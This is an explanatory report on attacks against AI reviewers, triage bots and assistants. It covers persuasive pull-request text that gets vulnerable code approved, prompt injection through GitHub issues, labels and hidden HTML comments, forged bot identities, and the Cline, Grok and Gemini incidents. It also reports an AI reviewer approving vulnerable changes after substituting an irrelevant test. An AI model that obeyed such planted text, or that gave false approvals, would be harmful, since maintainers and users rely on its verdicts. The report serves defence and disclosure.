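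| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

With the claim, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o-mini was never good at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones, and the claim mostly reversed its default answer. Under the neutral prompt, it passed just 3.2% of the fixed files, so it was calling nearly everything vulnerable. With the claim, it called nearly everything safe. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI security reviewers respond to outside evidence, describes a similar result from a separate study of eight models by Shahriar and colleagues. Cues of this kind mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and had less effect on how well it told vulnerable code from safe code.

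At these rates, an all-clear was also weak evidence that a file was secure. With the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 passed 12.0% of fixed files and 4.3% of vulnerable ones, so an all-clear was about 2.8 times as likely for a fixed file. Suppose honest submitters say nothing about security and attackers always claim that their code is secure. Opus 4.5 would then pass 12.0% of the honest submitters' fixed files and 11.2% of the attackers' vulnerable ones, and a maintainer would learn almost nothing from an all-clear. In practice, honest people also say that their code is safe, so the real ratio would probably fall between these two cases.

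The test was harsher than an ordinary review in some ways. Half the files had more than about 700 lines, and the models had to judge whole files rather than a small change. Alexopoulos and colleagues also examined 240 apparent false alarms on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to real but unrelated bugs. But the detection rates overstate how well the models did. For five of the six models, most flags on vulnerable files under the neutral prompt cited the wrong problem.

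The researchers then tested working review systems in private copies of real projects. They got 32 of 33 reintroduced vulnerabilities past Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review bot, by tailoring the text that accompanied the code.

They did not try these submissions on human reviewers, and they expect people would find them suspicious. The GitInject team counted an attack as successful when the review left out the flaw, whether or not anyone read the review. So neither study measured whether a human believed the verdict. In the earlier arithmetic, both studies estimate p, the chance of getting the bot to endorse something false, but not b, the chance that a reader then acts on it.

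### Removing the submitter's description

A project can protect its AI reviewer from persuasive text by removing that text before the review. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the attacks that had worked. Removing only the pull request's description cut the number of successful attacks from 17 to 5 on Claude Code and from 15 to 11 on CodeRabbit. When the team also removed the persuasive text in commit messages and code comments, one attack still worked on Claude Code and three on CodeRabbit. The reviewers had accepted these same four changes when the team submitted them without persuasive text, so the defence eliminated the effect of the framing but could not help with flaws that the reviewers missed anyway.

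*Trusting the Tool* summarises a similar finding from *ALIBI*, a study of misleading code comments. Separating the code from comments that the model could not verify protected the model better than telling it to distrust them. But the problem may not affect every model. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though the test used only 100 samples.

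Removing descriptions has a drawback, because they help a reviewer understand what a change is for and can even expose an attack. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried cruder claims of safety, the reviewers caught some of the changes because the code did the opposite of what the description said. The team tested removal only on malicious changes, so it isn't clear how much it would harm reviews of honest ones. A project could perhaps run the security review on the code alone and use a separate review to compare the code with the description.

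Removing the pull request's description would not have stopped GitInject's main attack, because the agent loads a configuration file separately. But two attacks in that study still worked with the token, tool and Markdown measures in place, and both relied on the description. Removing it as well would presumably stop both, though neither team tested the combination.

### Newer reviewers

Later tests suggest that stronger models are harder to persuade. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) gave eight reviewers about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities under 15 kinds of misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind, while weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective ones. These rates apply to a deliberately difficult set, since the benchmark included only pull requests that had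 fooled at least one of two smaller models.

The most effective descriptions made claims the reviewer could not check, such as that somebody had already approved the change. GLM-5 accepted some vulnerable changes because their descriptions claimed an earlier approval, but it rejected more than 80% of the same changes when they came with other descriptions. A bot that approves a change because of an invented approval makes the invented one look real. Melo and colleagues warn against treating a reviewer's approval as evidence that someone has vetted a change, unless the review process verifies the claims behind it.

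*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the text-only approach from the framing study on newer models. It worked for 13 of 159 vulnerabilities against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 of 159 against GPT-5.5. Both rates are far below the framing study's 32 of 33, but better models may explain only part of the difference. The newer reviewers could run the code, and the attacker got at most five attempts instead of up to eleven.

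The same team found that attackers did better when they could also revise the code in response to the reviewer's objections, succeeding in 33 of 159 cases against Sonnet 5 and 25 against GPT-5.5. When they could change the description and reply to the reviewer as well, they succeeded in 70 cases (44%) against Sonnet 5. Removing the description would have little effect on an attack that relies on the code itself.

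Gong and colleagues tried several defences on the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5. A different model, Claude Fable 5.1, caught 18 of them. Sonnet 5 itself caught 23 when told to check whether the change removed the underlying security problem, and 29 when given a working exploit to run against the code. None of these defences led the reviewer to reject a genuine fix. A maintainer will rarely have an exploit for a flaw that nobody has found yet, so a project should expect to catch fewer than 29. Even with the exploit, Sonnet 5 approved four vulnerable changes, in one case after substituting a test for a different flaw. A maintainer who reads that a bot has tested a change therefore also needs to know what the test checked.

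## Labels and triage decisions that start other work

A label is a short tag, such as "bug" or "duplicate", that people use to sort a project's issues. A maintainer can read a review bot's comment before deciding whether to act on it, but a label often takes effect without anyone reading it, because other software may rank, hide or close the issue based on the label. Applying a label is a low-privilege action, since it changes no code and grants no access, but an outsider who influences the label also influences whatever happens because of it.

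### From a stranger's issue to a label

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in the public GitHub project openai/codex, and uses Codex to label issues that people open there. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a simplified version of this labeller as their main example in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. "Agentic Workflow Injection" is their name for a flaw that lets an outsider's text reach an AI agent in a workflow and influence what the agent or a later step does.

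When someone opens an issue, the workflow puts the issue's title and body into a prompt, together with the maintainers' instructions for choosing labels. Codex returns a list of labels, and a second job adds them to the issue. Whoever opened the issue has therefore written part of the prompt, and can use it to argue for a particular label or to give Codex instructions.

The labeller is vulnerable to both kinds of injection that Wang and colleagues distinguish. In "prompt-to-agent" injection, the text steers an agent that can act through its own tools. In "prompt-to-script" injection, the text changes the agent's answer, which an ordinary script then acts on.

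In an April 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the job that runs Codex can only read the project, and only a second job, which adds the labels, can write to issues. This limits what a hijacked agent could do directly, but the second job checks only that Codex's answer contains a list, not which labels are on it. Only the prompt restricts Codex to a set of 24 labels, so a hijacked agent could probably get any of the project's other labels added. Checking the answer against a fixed list would prevent that, but not a wrong choice among the 24.

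The damage in this project is probably small. The script takes the issue's number from GitHub, not from Codex, so strangers can only get their own issues mislabelled. Most of the 24 labels only name a topic, such as Windows or the command line. The same design could do more harm in a project where more depends on the labels. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

### What a label can set off

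| What the label does | Who relies on it | What a wrong label costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a report | Maintainers deciding what to fix first | A serious bug waits while they work on a trivial one |
| Routes it to a team | The team responsible for that part of the software | The right people don't see the report until someone forwards it |
| Hides it from a filtered list | Anyone who works from that list | The report stays open, but hardly anyone finds it |
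| Closes it as a duplicate or as invalid | The reporter and other people with the same bug | A real bug stays unfixed, and people report it again |
| Marks a pull request as safe to test | Maintainers, and the machines that run the tests | A stranger's code runs, possibly with access to secrets |
| Starts another workflow | Whoever set up that workflow | Anything the workflow may do, including changing code |

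GitHub does not start new workflows from events caused by a job's own token, which offers some protection in the last two cases. The openai/codex labeller uses that token, so its labels should not start another workflow directly. The rule does not cover a bot that labels issues with a different credential, such as one belonging to a separately installed app.

A bot's label can also affect a workflow that starts for some other reason and then checks for the label. Suppose a project tests outsiders' pull requests only if they carry a "safe to test" label, and its triage bot can apply that label. A stranger who persuades the bot to apply it can then start the tests by updating the pull request. Wang and colleagues count these label checks as an effective guard and recommend that maintainers apply the labels. The guard stops working if an agent that reads strangers' text can apply the same label.

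On the public issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent that can only label issues can cause them to be closed and locked. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) describes the process, but azkore had Claude research and write the analysis, so the figures need some caution. A Claude model labels every new issue, and its instructions forbid it to comment. A separate script runs twice a day and closes issues whose labels have passed a time limit, which is three days for "invalid" and seven for "needs-repro". GitHub's rule about tokens doesn't stop the script, because it runs on a schedule. Another workflow locks closed issues after seven days, so nobody can add to them. A wrong "invalid" label can therefore end discussion of a real bug within about ten days.

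### Reports closed or misranked by mistake

That script closed reports it should have left open. In a note on the fix, Anthropic says the script checked only how long an issue had carried its label and ignored comments posted since. It closed active issues, including number 11792, even after users had replied to a warning that the issue was about to close. Anthropic told the triage bot to remove the "stale" label when a person comments, made the script check for such comments itself, and exempted every issue with at least ten upvotes. The original labels may well have been correct when the bot applied them, but they were out of date by the time the script acted on them.

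A correct "duplicate" label can also do harm, because the tracker can match a new report to an old one that it has already closed and locked, leaving users with no open report to add evidence to. According to azkore, the tracker had closed 10,069 of the 32,769 issues ever filed as duplicates by 14 March 2026. The count doesn't show how many of those labels were wrong. azkore also describes a cluster of at least 12 reports about Claude Code losing track of saved sessions. The tracker had closed four of them as duplicates while the bug persisted, though those four may really have been duplicates.

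Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, had a similar problem without any AI. In January 2025 its maintainers began automatically closing issues after two years without activity, and they later shortened the period to 18 months. Hernanz (2026) writes in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that the rule closed some reports the team should have kept, because an old issue may describe a real bug that nobody has revisited.

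The team then built an AI agent to investigate each open issue, and maintainers read its evidence before closing anything. Between 10 August and 4 September 2026 the project closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review, and only three had reopened. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. That may be true, but there were probably more than three mistakes. An issue reopens this way only if someone notices the closure and objects within 14 days, and the people who reported old bugs may have moved on. Some of the issues had been closed for less than 14 days when Hernanz counted.

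Next.js has since begun closing up to 25 of the clearest cases a week based on agents' judgment, without a maintainer. One agent has to be at least 80% confident, and a second looks for reasons to keep the issue open. Neither agent can close issues itself, and a separate workflow acts on their answer, much as in the openai/codex labeller. The team also instructed the investigating agent to ignore any instructions in an issue. Wang and colleagues don't count such an instruction as a guard, because it is in the same prompt as the text the model is supposed to resist. The second agent is a better safeguard, although an issue that misleads the first agent might also mislead the second.

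Mistakes matter more when the reports are about security flaws. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company uses AI to assess reports from outside researchers. The system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. The agreement rate doesn't show how often it rejected a real flaw, which is usually a worse mistake than taking a false alarm seriously. A second AI reviewer found problems in roughly 15% of the first one's assessments, including severity scores that followed the researcher's own claims too closely. As in the framing study of AI code reviewers, a confident description could sway the model without giving it any instructions.

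Elastic considers hidden instructions in a report, for example to change its severity, the most likely attack on the system, so a person makes the final decision on each report the system assesses. But the reports arrive through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers for finding flaws, and the system only assesses those that HackerOne's AI has already sent forward for validation. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, says HackerOne's agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear duplicates, spam and other simple cases about as accurately as human analysts or better. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it, which is a useful safeguard but depends on the researcher objecting.

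All of these mistakes were accidental. There seems to be no documented case of an outsider deliberately getting an AI agent to close or downgrade somebody else's report. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a maliciously closed report would look much like any other closed report.

### How many workflows outsiders can influence

To find out how common the openai/codex labeller's design is, Wang and colleagues first looked at "actions", the reusable components from which maintainers build workflows. They collected 1,033 actions identified as AI-assisted through GitHub's marketplace or their own searches. A language model classified each action from its documentation, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the details in a sample of 100.

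Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had an explicit control over who could start them, though 301 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model. The 21 include two of the most popular actions, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's equivalent, which together appear in roughly two-fifths of the workflows in the study. Maintainers can switch the control off by allowing every user, as openai/codex does for its labeller. This is hard to avoid because the labeller has to handle issues from strangers.

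The researchers then scanned 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories with a program called TaintAWI. It reads the workflow files without running them and traces where text from an issue, a comment or a pull request could go. If that text reaches a model's prompt, the program treats the model's answer as possibly influenced by it and traces where the answer goes. In 881 workflows it found a path from an outsider's text to an agent or to a script that acts on a model's answer. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of them, which left 519 findings. The team reviewed these by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, about 3.7% of the workflows scanned.

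"Exploitable" here means that an outsider could get text into the prompt, the agent or a later script could act on the result, and no effective access check prevented this. It does not mean that the researchers attacked those 496 projects or that each project's model would have followed an attacker's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues, who did run attacks, found that some models resisted text in a pull request's description every time. The 496 cases show where an attacker can try, but not the chance that an attempt works, which is p in the earlier arithmetic. They also give little indication of how bad the result would be. In 391 of them, the workflow could change something on GitHub, but that might mean anything from adding a topic label to editing a pull request. In 307, the agent or script could run commands.

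The total could be too low, because the team checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed. However, many of the 496 cases share an origin. Of the 519 findings, 93 were copies of an outdated GitHub template that posts an AI summary of each new issue. The template put the summary into a command in a way that meant part of the summary could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but the correction did not change existing copies.

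The results also differ between actions. GitHub's own ai-inference action, which does not restrict who can start it, appears in 795 workflows, and 393 of those were exploitable. For Claude Code Action, 13 out of 5,212 were. Different uses probably explain part of the gap, since many projects use ai-inference to summarise strangers' issues. The gap still suggests that a sensible default in a popular action protects far more projects than asking each maintainer to add a check. Only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective check written by their own maintainers.

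Google published an example workflow in which its Gemini model read a batch of issues and returned each issue's number with new labels for it. A script checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to an issue in the batch, so an attacker could have written an issue that made the workflow relabel someone else's issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example or close variants of it, and Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw. Anthropic has made a similar change to the scripts its triage agent uses, which now take the issue's number from GitHub instead of from the agent. In its note on the change, Anthropic gives simplicity as the reason and doesn't mention an attack.

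### A label that altered an authorised run

In some projects, adding a label to an issue starts an agent. With Claude Code Action, for example, a maintainer can add a label such as "claude", and Claude then carries out the task described in the issue and pushes the result to the project. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha describes a flaw that the security company CodeAnt AI reported to Anthropic in August 2026. The flaw let someone without permission to start such a run change its input.

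That person would be a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, which allows commenting and managing labels but not changing code. Claude Code Action had two checks that should have kept the collaborator out. It required whoever added the label to have permission to change the project's code, and it ignored comments posted or edited after the label was added, so that nobody could add new material after a maintainer had approved the run.

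However, the checks relied on different events. To find when the maintainer had added the label, the software searched the issue's history for the latest time anyone had added a label with that name. After a maintainer started a run, the collaborator could post a comment, remove the label and add it again. If the run had not yet collected the comments, it would use the later time as its cutoff and include the new comment.

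CodeAnt AI tested this with a task that told Claude to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The collaborator's comment contained a value and no instructions. Whenever the collaborator had reapplied the label, the software wrote that value to the file and pushed it to the test repository. In matching runs without the second label, it wrote nothing. The test appears to have used a local stand-in for the AI model, so it shows that the comment got through but not how a live model would respond. A live model probably would have copied the value, since the maintainer had asked for that.

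Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity. Exploiting it required a collaborator's account, good timing and a task that used the comments. Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August, and recommends tying both checks to the event that started the run. Checking who had authorised the run would not have exposed the problem, because a maintainer had authorised it. A "safe to test" label has the same weakness if the submitter can change the code after a maintainer applies it.

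### The Cline incident

A triage bot can also endanger a project without anyone relying on its labels or comments. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to triage new issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the workflow put the issue's title straight into the prompt. The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token but had let the agent run commands on the workflow's machine.

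In a copy of the project, adnanthekhan showed that a misleading issue title could get the agent to install an attacker's software. The attacker could then have used that software to plant altered components in GitHub's cache, where workflows store downloaded components for later runs to reuse. The triage workflow shared this cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, so the attacker could have stolen that workflow's publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases.

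adnanthekhan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow that day and said it had replaced its credentials. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line tool, and the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version. Cline's advisory, which appears as the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), says the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless program. Cline withdrew its recommendation of that version after about eight hours. Its extensions for code editors were not affected.

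It isn't certain that the triage bot led to this release. Nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests someone tampered with the cache, and on 10 February an anonymous person told adnanthekhan that they held working Cline credentials. adnanthekhan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline has confirmed that someone published the release with an exposed token, but that doesn't show how they got the token.

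If the intruder did come in through the bot, this attack, like "Comment and Control", was prompt injection but not trust laundering. adnanthekhan recommended limiting the triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needed. That would have blocked the route to the release tokens, but a stranger could still have influenced how the agent triaged an issue.

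## Software that trusts any account named as a bot

Cline let anyone with a GitHub account start its triage agent. By default, Claude Code Action is supposed to run only for people who have permission to change the project's code, but until January 2026 an exception for bots let almost anyone start it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how the exception worked and how an outsider could have used it to take over a project.

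### A name that anyone could get

The software first checked the name of the "actor", the account whose action had started the workflow. It approved any actor whose name ended in "[bot]" and looked up permissions only for the others. RyotaK says this seems reasonable at first, because administrators normally install the GitHub Apps that work in their projects, so they should have chosen any bot that acts there.

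But anyone can register a GitHub App and install it on a project of their own. The app can then open issues and pull requests in any public project, as an ordinary user can, even if nobody there has installed it. An attacker's app would have a name ending in "[bot]", so it would pass the check, and Claude would read whatever the app posted.

This could work when a project used Claude in "agent mode", where the workflow gives Claude a set task, such as triaging each new issue. In "tag mode", where Claude waits for someone to mention it, a second check confirmed that the actor was a human user and kept the attacker's app out. Agent mode lacked that check. Anthropic's *Security* page for the action said in November 2025 that apps and bots could not start it by default, so maintainers who read it would have thought they were protected.

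In test repositories, RyotaK used a hostile issue to get Claude to reveal credentials from the machine running the workflow. An attacker could exchange these for a token with permission to change the project's code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the project where it develops Claude Code Action, so an attacker could have added malicious code to the action and reached the projects that use it.

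### Which products, and when

RyotaK, of the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and says Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. The fix, first released in version 1.0.30, added the human-user check to agent mode. RyotaK also reported several related problems, which took until the spring to resolve, and says they were all fixed in version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total.

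Anthropic says in its public note that the change prevents loops in which Claude's own commits keep starting Claude, and doesn't mention outsiders. A maintainer who had tied a workflow to an older version would have had little reason to update before RyotaK published the details in June.

The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used the bot exception against a real target. Attackers did exploit a related mistake, in which maintainers let any user start the agent. RyotaK gives the Cline release as an example, though the triage bot's role is unconfirmed.

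OpenAI's equivalent action used the same test. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that both companies' software checked only the end of the account's name, not whether the app had any standing in the project. In OpenAI's case this mattered only if maintainers had turned on a setting. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the setting let bot accounts skip the check for write access and was off by default. A maintainer might have turned it on for one familiar bot without realising that it admitted every app on GitHub. Wiz gives no version numbers for OpenAI's action and mentions no attacks that used the flaw.

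OpenAI has since narrowed the setting to GitHub's own github-actions bot and added a separate list for other bots that maintainers want to allow. Anthropic still lets maintainers allow all bots, but its security page now warns that an allowed bot doesn't have to be installed on the project or have write access. Both actions already had a check on who could start the agent, while Wang and colleagues found an explicit control of this kind in only 21 of 1,033 actions.

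### Three facts behind one name

The name shows only that the account is a bot, but the check also treated it as proof that this project had installed the bot and that its current message was safe to act on.

A list of allowed bots comes closer to establishing the second, but it can fail if the software compares only names. Wiz points out that an attacker can register an app under an allowed name if that name is free. Wiz calls these "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with web addresses that others can take over once the owner lets them lapse.

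A bot that the project installed can still bring in an outsider's code. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* describes how an outsider can get the genuine Dependabot to update a pull request that contains the outsider's code. GitHub then records Dependabot as the actor, and a workflow that automatically merges Dependabot's changes may merge the outsider's code too. Wiz used the same technique to start Claude Code Action in a test project that allowed Dependabot. Security researchers call a program in Dependabot's position a "confused deputy" because an outsider gets it to use its own authority on the outsider's behalf.

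The technique works because the actor is whoever triggered the event, not necessarily the author of the commit or pull request, as Sonar explains in its code-checking rules. zizmor, a tool that checks workflow files for security mistakes, flags conditions that rely on a bot's name.

The same problem can arise when the trusted account belongs to a person. RyotaK found that an attacker with permission to edit issues could wait for a trusted user to open one, then change its text before Claude read it. Claude would then read the attacker's instructions in a run that the trusted user had started. Anthropic now ignores text edited after the run begins. The label flaw that CodeAnt AI reported in August was another example of this problem.

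A better check would identify the app by something a newcomer can't register, such as its permanent ID number on GitHub. It would then confirm that the project has installed the app and given it the permissions the task needs. GitHub does part of this in its Agentic Workflows, where a bot on the allowed list must also be active on the repository before it can start a run.

Checking the account can't establish whether the message is safe. The software can also check who wrote each piece of text the agent will read, and leave out text from untrusted people. But if the agent's job is to read strangers' reports, that text has to stay in. The maintainers then have to assume that a stranger may sometimes control the agent, and give it no secrets or permissions that would make this dangerous. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, which is a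 good reason not to rely on the agent's own restrictions.

### What agents read and people don't see

Many projects now run several agents, which leave notes for one another in issues and pull requests. People following the same discussion usually can't see these notes. GitHub stores each post as plain text with formatting marks, and the text can include HTML comments, which web developers use for remarks in a page's source. GitHub leaves these comments out when it converts the text into a web page, but most agents receive the stored text, so they read the comments as well. Microsoft has found attackers using HTML comments in public projects to give instructions to AI agents.

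In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub items to find out how common such text is. These included every public issue and pull request that people and bots opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial record of GitHub activity that goes further back and includes comments.

After a filter removed routine markers and posts from well-known bots, 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it meant for people or ordinary software. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from the project's template, a form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, so the person who opened the item hadn't written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about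 16 per million items searched.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request for the AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing other people's agents | 345 | A template tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
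| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Instructions to send the workflow's secrets to an outside server |

The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but after a review by hand, the researchers agreed about only 32. Another 101 were notes from projects to their own agents, which resembled attacks because they contained orders.

The 1,519 coordination notes came from 178 projects. Nakibly and Babo counted a note in this group only if they had evidence that the project had written it and that an AI model or its supporting software read it. Project owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of the notes, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. The notes are mostly benign because the people giving the instructions are in charge of the agents that receive them. An HTML comment is a convenient place for such a note because it stays with the issue without cluttering the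 page for human readers.

In one set of projects, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. It leaves the task alone if another agent claimed it first. Elsewhere, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which agent should handle an issue. In ClickHouse, a database project, a maintainer used a hidden note to tell the AI reviewer to include a particular word in its report.

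Coordination notes are still mainly a habit of small projects built around agents. Five projects account for 56% of the notes, and the typical project in the group has only one star (GitHub's version of a bookmark). But the practice is spreading quickly, with the rate in new issues and pull requests rising from 1.9 notes per million in June to 10.1 in September. The true number of notes is probably much higher than 1,519, because nearly half were in comments, which the study covered only through GH Archive's small sample.

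### When an agent acts on another agent's comment

Anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same marker that a project's agents use. An agent or script that looks only for the marker would act on an outsider's copy, much as Claude Code Action accepted any name with the right ending. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. An attacker would gain the most from forging these. The researchers did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who posted them, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project used.

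In eight of the 43 attacks, the attacker took a cruder approach and tried to dictate an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework project, an attacker hid a note claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue and telling the triage agent to let it through. In an Azure project, three issues were written to make the triage agent change the labels on another pull request without reporting it.

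In June 2026, an attacker targeted adk-python, Google's toolkit for building agents, in an attempt similar to the false "confirmed safe" reply imagined at the start. Hidden text in a pull request instructed the triage agent to post a comment saying that the project's bot had verified the pull request, and not to mention the instruction. The study doesn't establish whether the agent complied, but the attacker was evidently trying to use the bot's account to make the pull request seem trustworthy.

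Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five recent models with simulated tools, running each attack once on each model. Four of the models never followed the hidden instructions. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, followed them in eight attacks, including four of the eight on an agent's verdict. The test only approximated the real workflows, but a project might well choose a small, cheap model for an agent that reads every new issue.

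None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed the HTML comments. GitHub already removes them before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue, but this also removes the notes that projects write there for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that agents see hidden text only from the project's own members and bots. Anthropic's action has a setting that limits whose comments Claude receives, which could be used for this.

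Filtering by author would stop an outsider from forging a marker, as long as the filter checks more than whether the name contains "[bot]". But if the adk-python agent had complied, the project's real bot would have posted the "verified" comment, and a second agent with such a filter might have accepted it.

A trusted account may therefore mislead another program, which applies a bad rule every time. A person who saw an unfamiliar app open an issue might have wondered who had installed it, but the check in Claude Code Action let every such app through. In the earlier arithmetic, s and b were probabilities between 0 and 1. For getting past this check, s was 0 for a stranger's ordinary account and b was 1 for the same stranger's app, although the attacker still had to get Claude to follow the text.

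Because a program behaves consistently, one correction can also change its behaviour everywhere. Within days of Anthropic's fix, AI code reviews stopped working in a Linux kernel testing project because the bots that started them were not on the allowed list. A developer there wrote that the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug" and added the bots to the list.

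## Public assistants that repeat an attacker's message

The bots discussed so far post on GitHub, where most readers are developers. Assistants made for the general public also repeat what outsiders write. xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, and Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot summarise people's email. Most of their readers can't test a claim the way Demir tested the myNetwork code.

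### Links that Grok copied from advertisements

Grok has its own account on X and replies in public when someone mentions it. Advertisers can pay X to show their posts widely, but X doesn't allow links in these promoted posts, to keep out scams and malware. In September 2025 Nati Tal, the head of the security research group Guardio Labs, reported that scammers were getting Grok to post the links for them.

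The scammers posted both the advertisement and the question that led Grok to repeat its link. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), they promoted adult videos as bait and hid the link below each video in a small "From:" field, which X apparently didn't scan. Hackread's *Scammers Exploit Grok AI With Video Ad Scam to Push Malware* adds that the scammers then replied to the advertisement and asked Grok where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the full address, which ForkLog says readers could click.

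Readers therefore saw a provocative video with a link from Grok's real account underneath. The reply was accurate, since the advertisement did give that address as its source. The scammers seem only to have asked an ordinary question, so training Grok to ignore planted instructions would probably not have helped, although security company ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity, classes the attack as a form of prompt injection. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* recommends scanning every field of a post and filtering the links in Grok's replies, which would address the problem more directly.

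Within a few days, Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. They generally kept posting until X suspended them. The links led to fake CAPTCHA tests and password-stealing malware, among other things. Some people probably installed the malware, but none of these reports identifies a victim or gives the number of people who clicked.

Hackread reports that some of the campaigns had more than 5 million views. That figure measures how often X showed the scammers' paid advertisements, and many viewers would not have opened the replies. If one viewer in 100 read Grok's reply and one in 100 of those readers clicked the link, 5 million views would produce 500 clicks. If both rates were one in ten, the same number of views would produce 50,000 clicks.

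Measuring how much Grok's name contributed would require comparing clicks on the link in Grok's reply with clicks on the same link posted in the same place by an ordinary account, and Guardio published no such comparison. Grok was useful to the scammers even if nobody trusted it, because it put a banned link under a popular advertisement. Tal also says that Grok's reply improved the link's standing in search results, but the reports don't measure this.

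It is unclear whether X fixed the problem. ThaiCERT wrote that Guardio had reported it to X and that fixes were under way. In December, Knowles (2025) asked X about Guardio's findings for a Chicago television station's report, *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links*. X replied only that the findings weren't true.

### A Grok reply that moved money

In May 2026, one of Grok's replies led to a loss of known size, although it misled a program rather than a person. Bankrbot, a bot that creates and transfers cryptocurrency tokens on X, could operate a wallet belonging to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the incident from public posts. The attacker used a post in Morse code that mentioned Grok. Grok decoded it and published the result, an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens from the wallet.

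A person reading the exchange would have seen a chatbot solving a puzzle, but Bankrbot treated the chatbot's reply as an order and sent 3 billion tokens to the attacker, who never needed the wallet's private key. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. As with the checks in Claude Code Action, knowing which account had acted wasn't enough, because someone else had chosen its words.

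### False security warnings in email summaries

Gmail users can ask Gemini to summarise an email. In July 2025 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, published a way for the sender to put a false warning in that summary. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains that the attacker controls only the email. The attacker hides part of the text from the recipient by making it white or setting its font size to zero, but Gemini still reads it in the underlying markup. In the demonstration, the hidden text was an instruction to add the warning, written as if it came from an administrator.

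Gemini ended its summary with a warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password, and gave a number to call. The recipient would have seen a harmless email and then an alert that seemed to come from Google. Anyone who called could have given the attacker their password. The email needed no links or attachments, so spam filters had little to catch. Unlike the Grok advertisements, this attack used prompt injection, and nothing the recipient could read supported the warning.

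Google told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in an attack (*Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). 0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each recipient would have to ask for a summary and act on it. Figueroa doesn't say how often the attack worked, though a journalist at Startup Daily also found the flaw in further tests.

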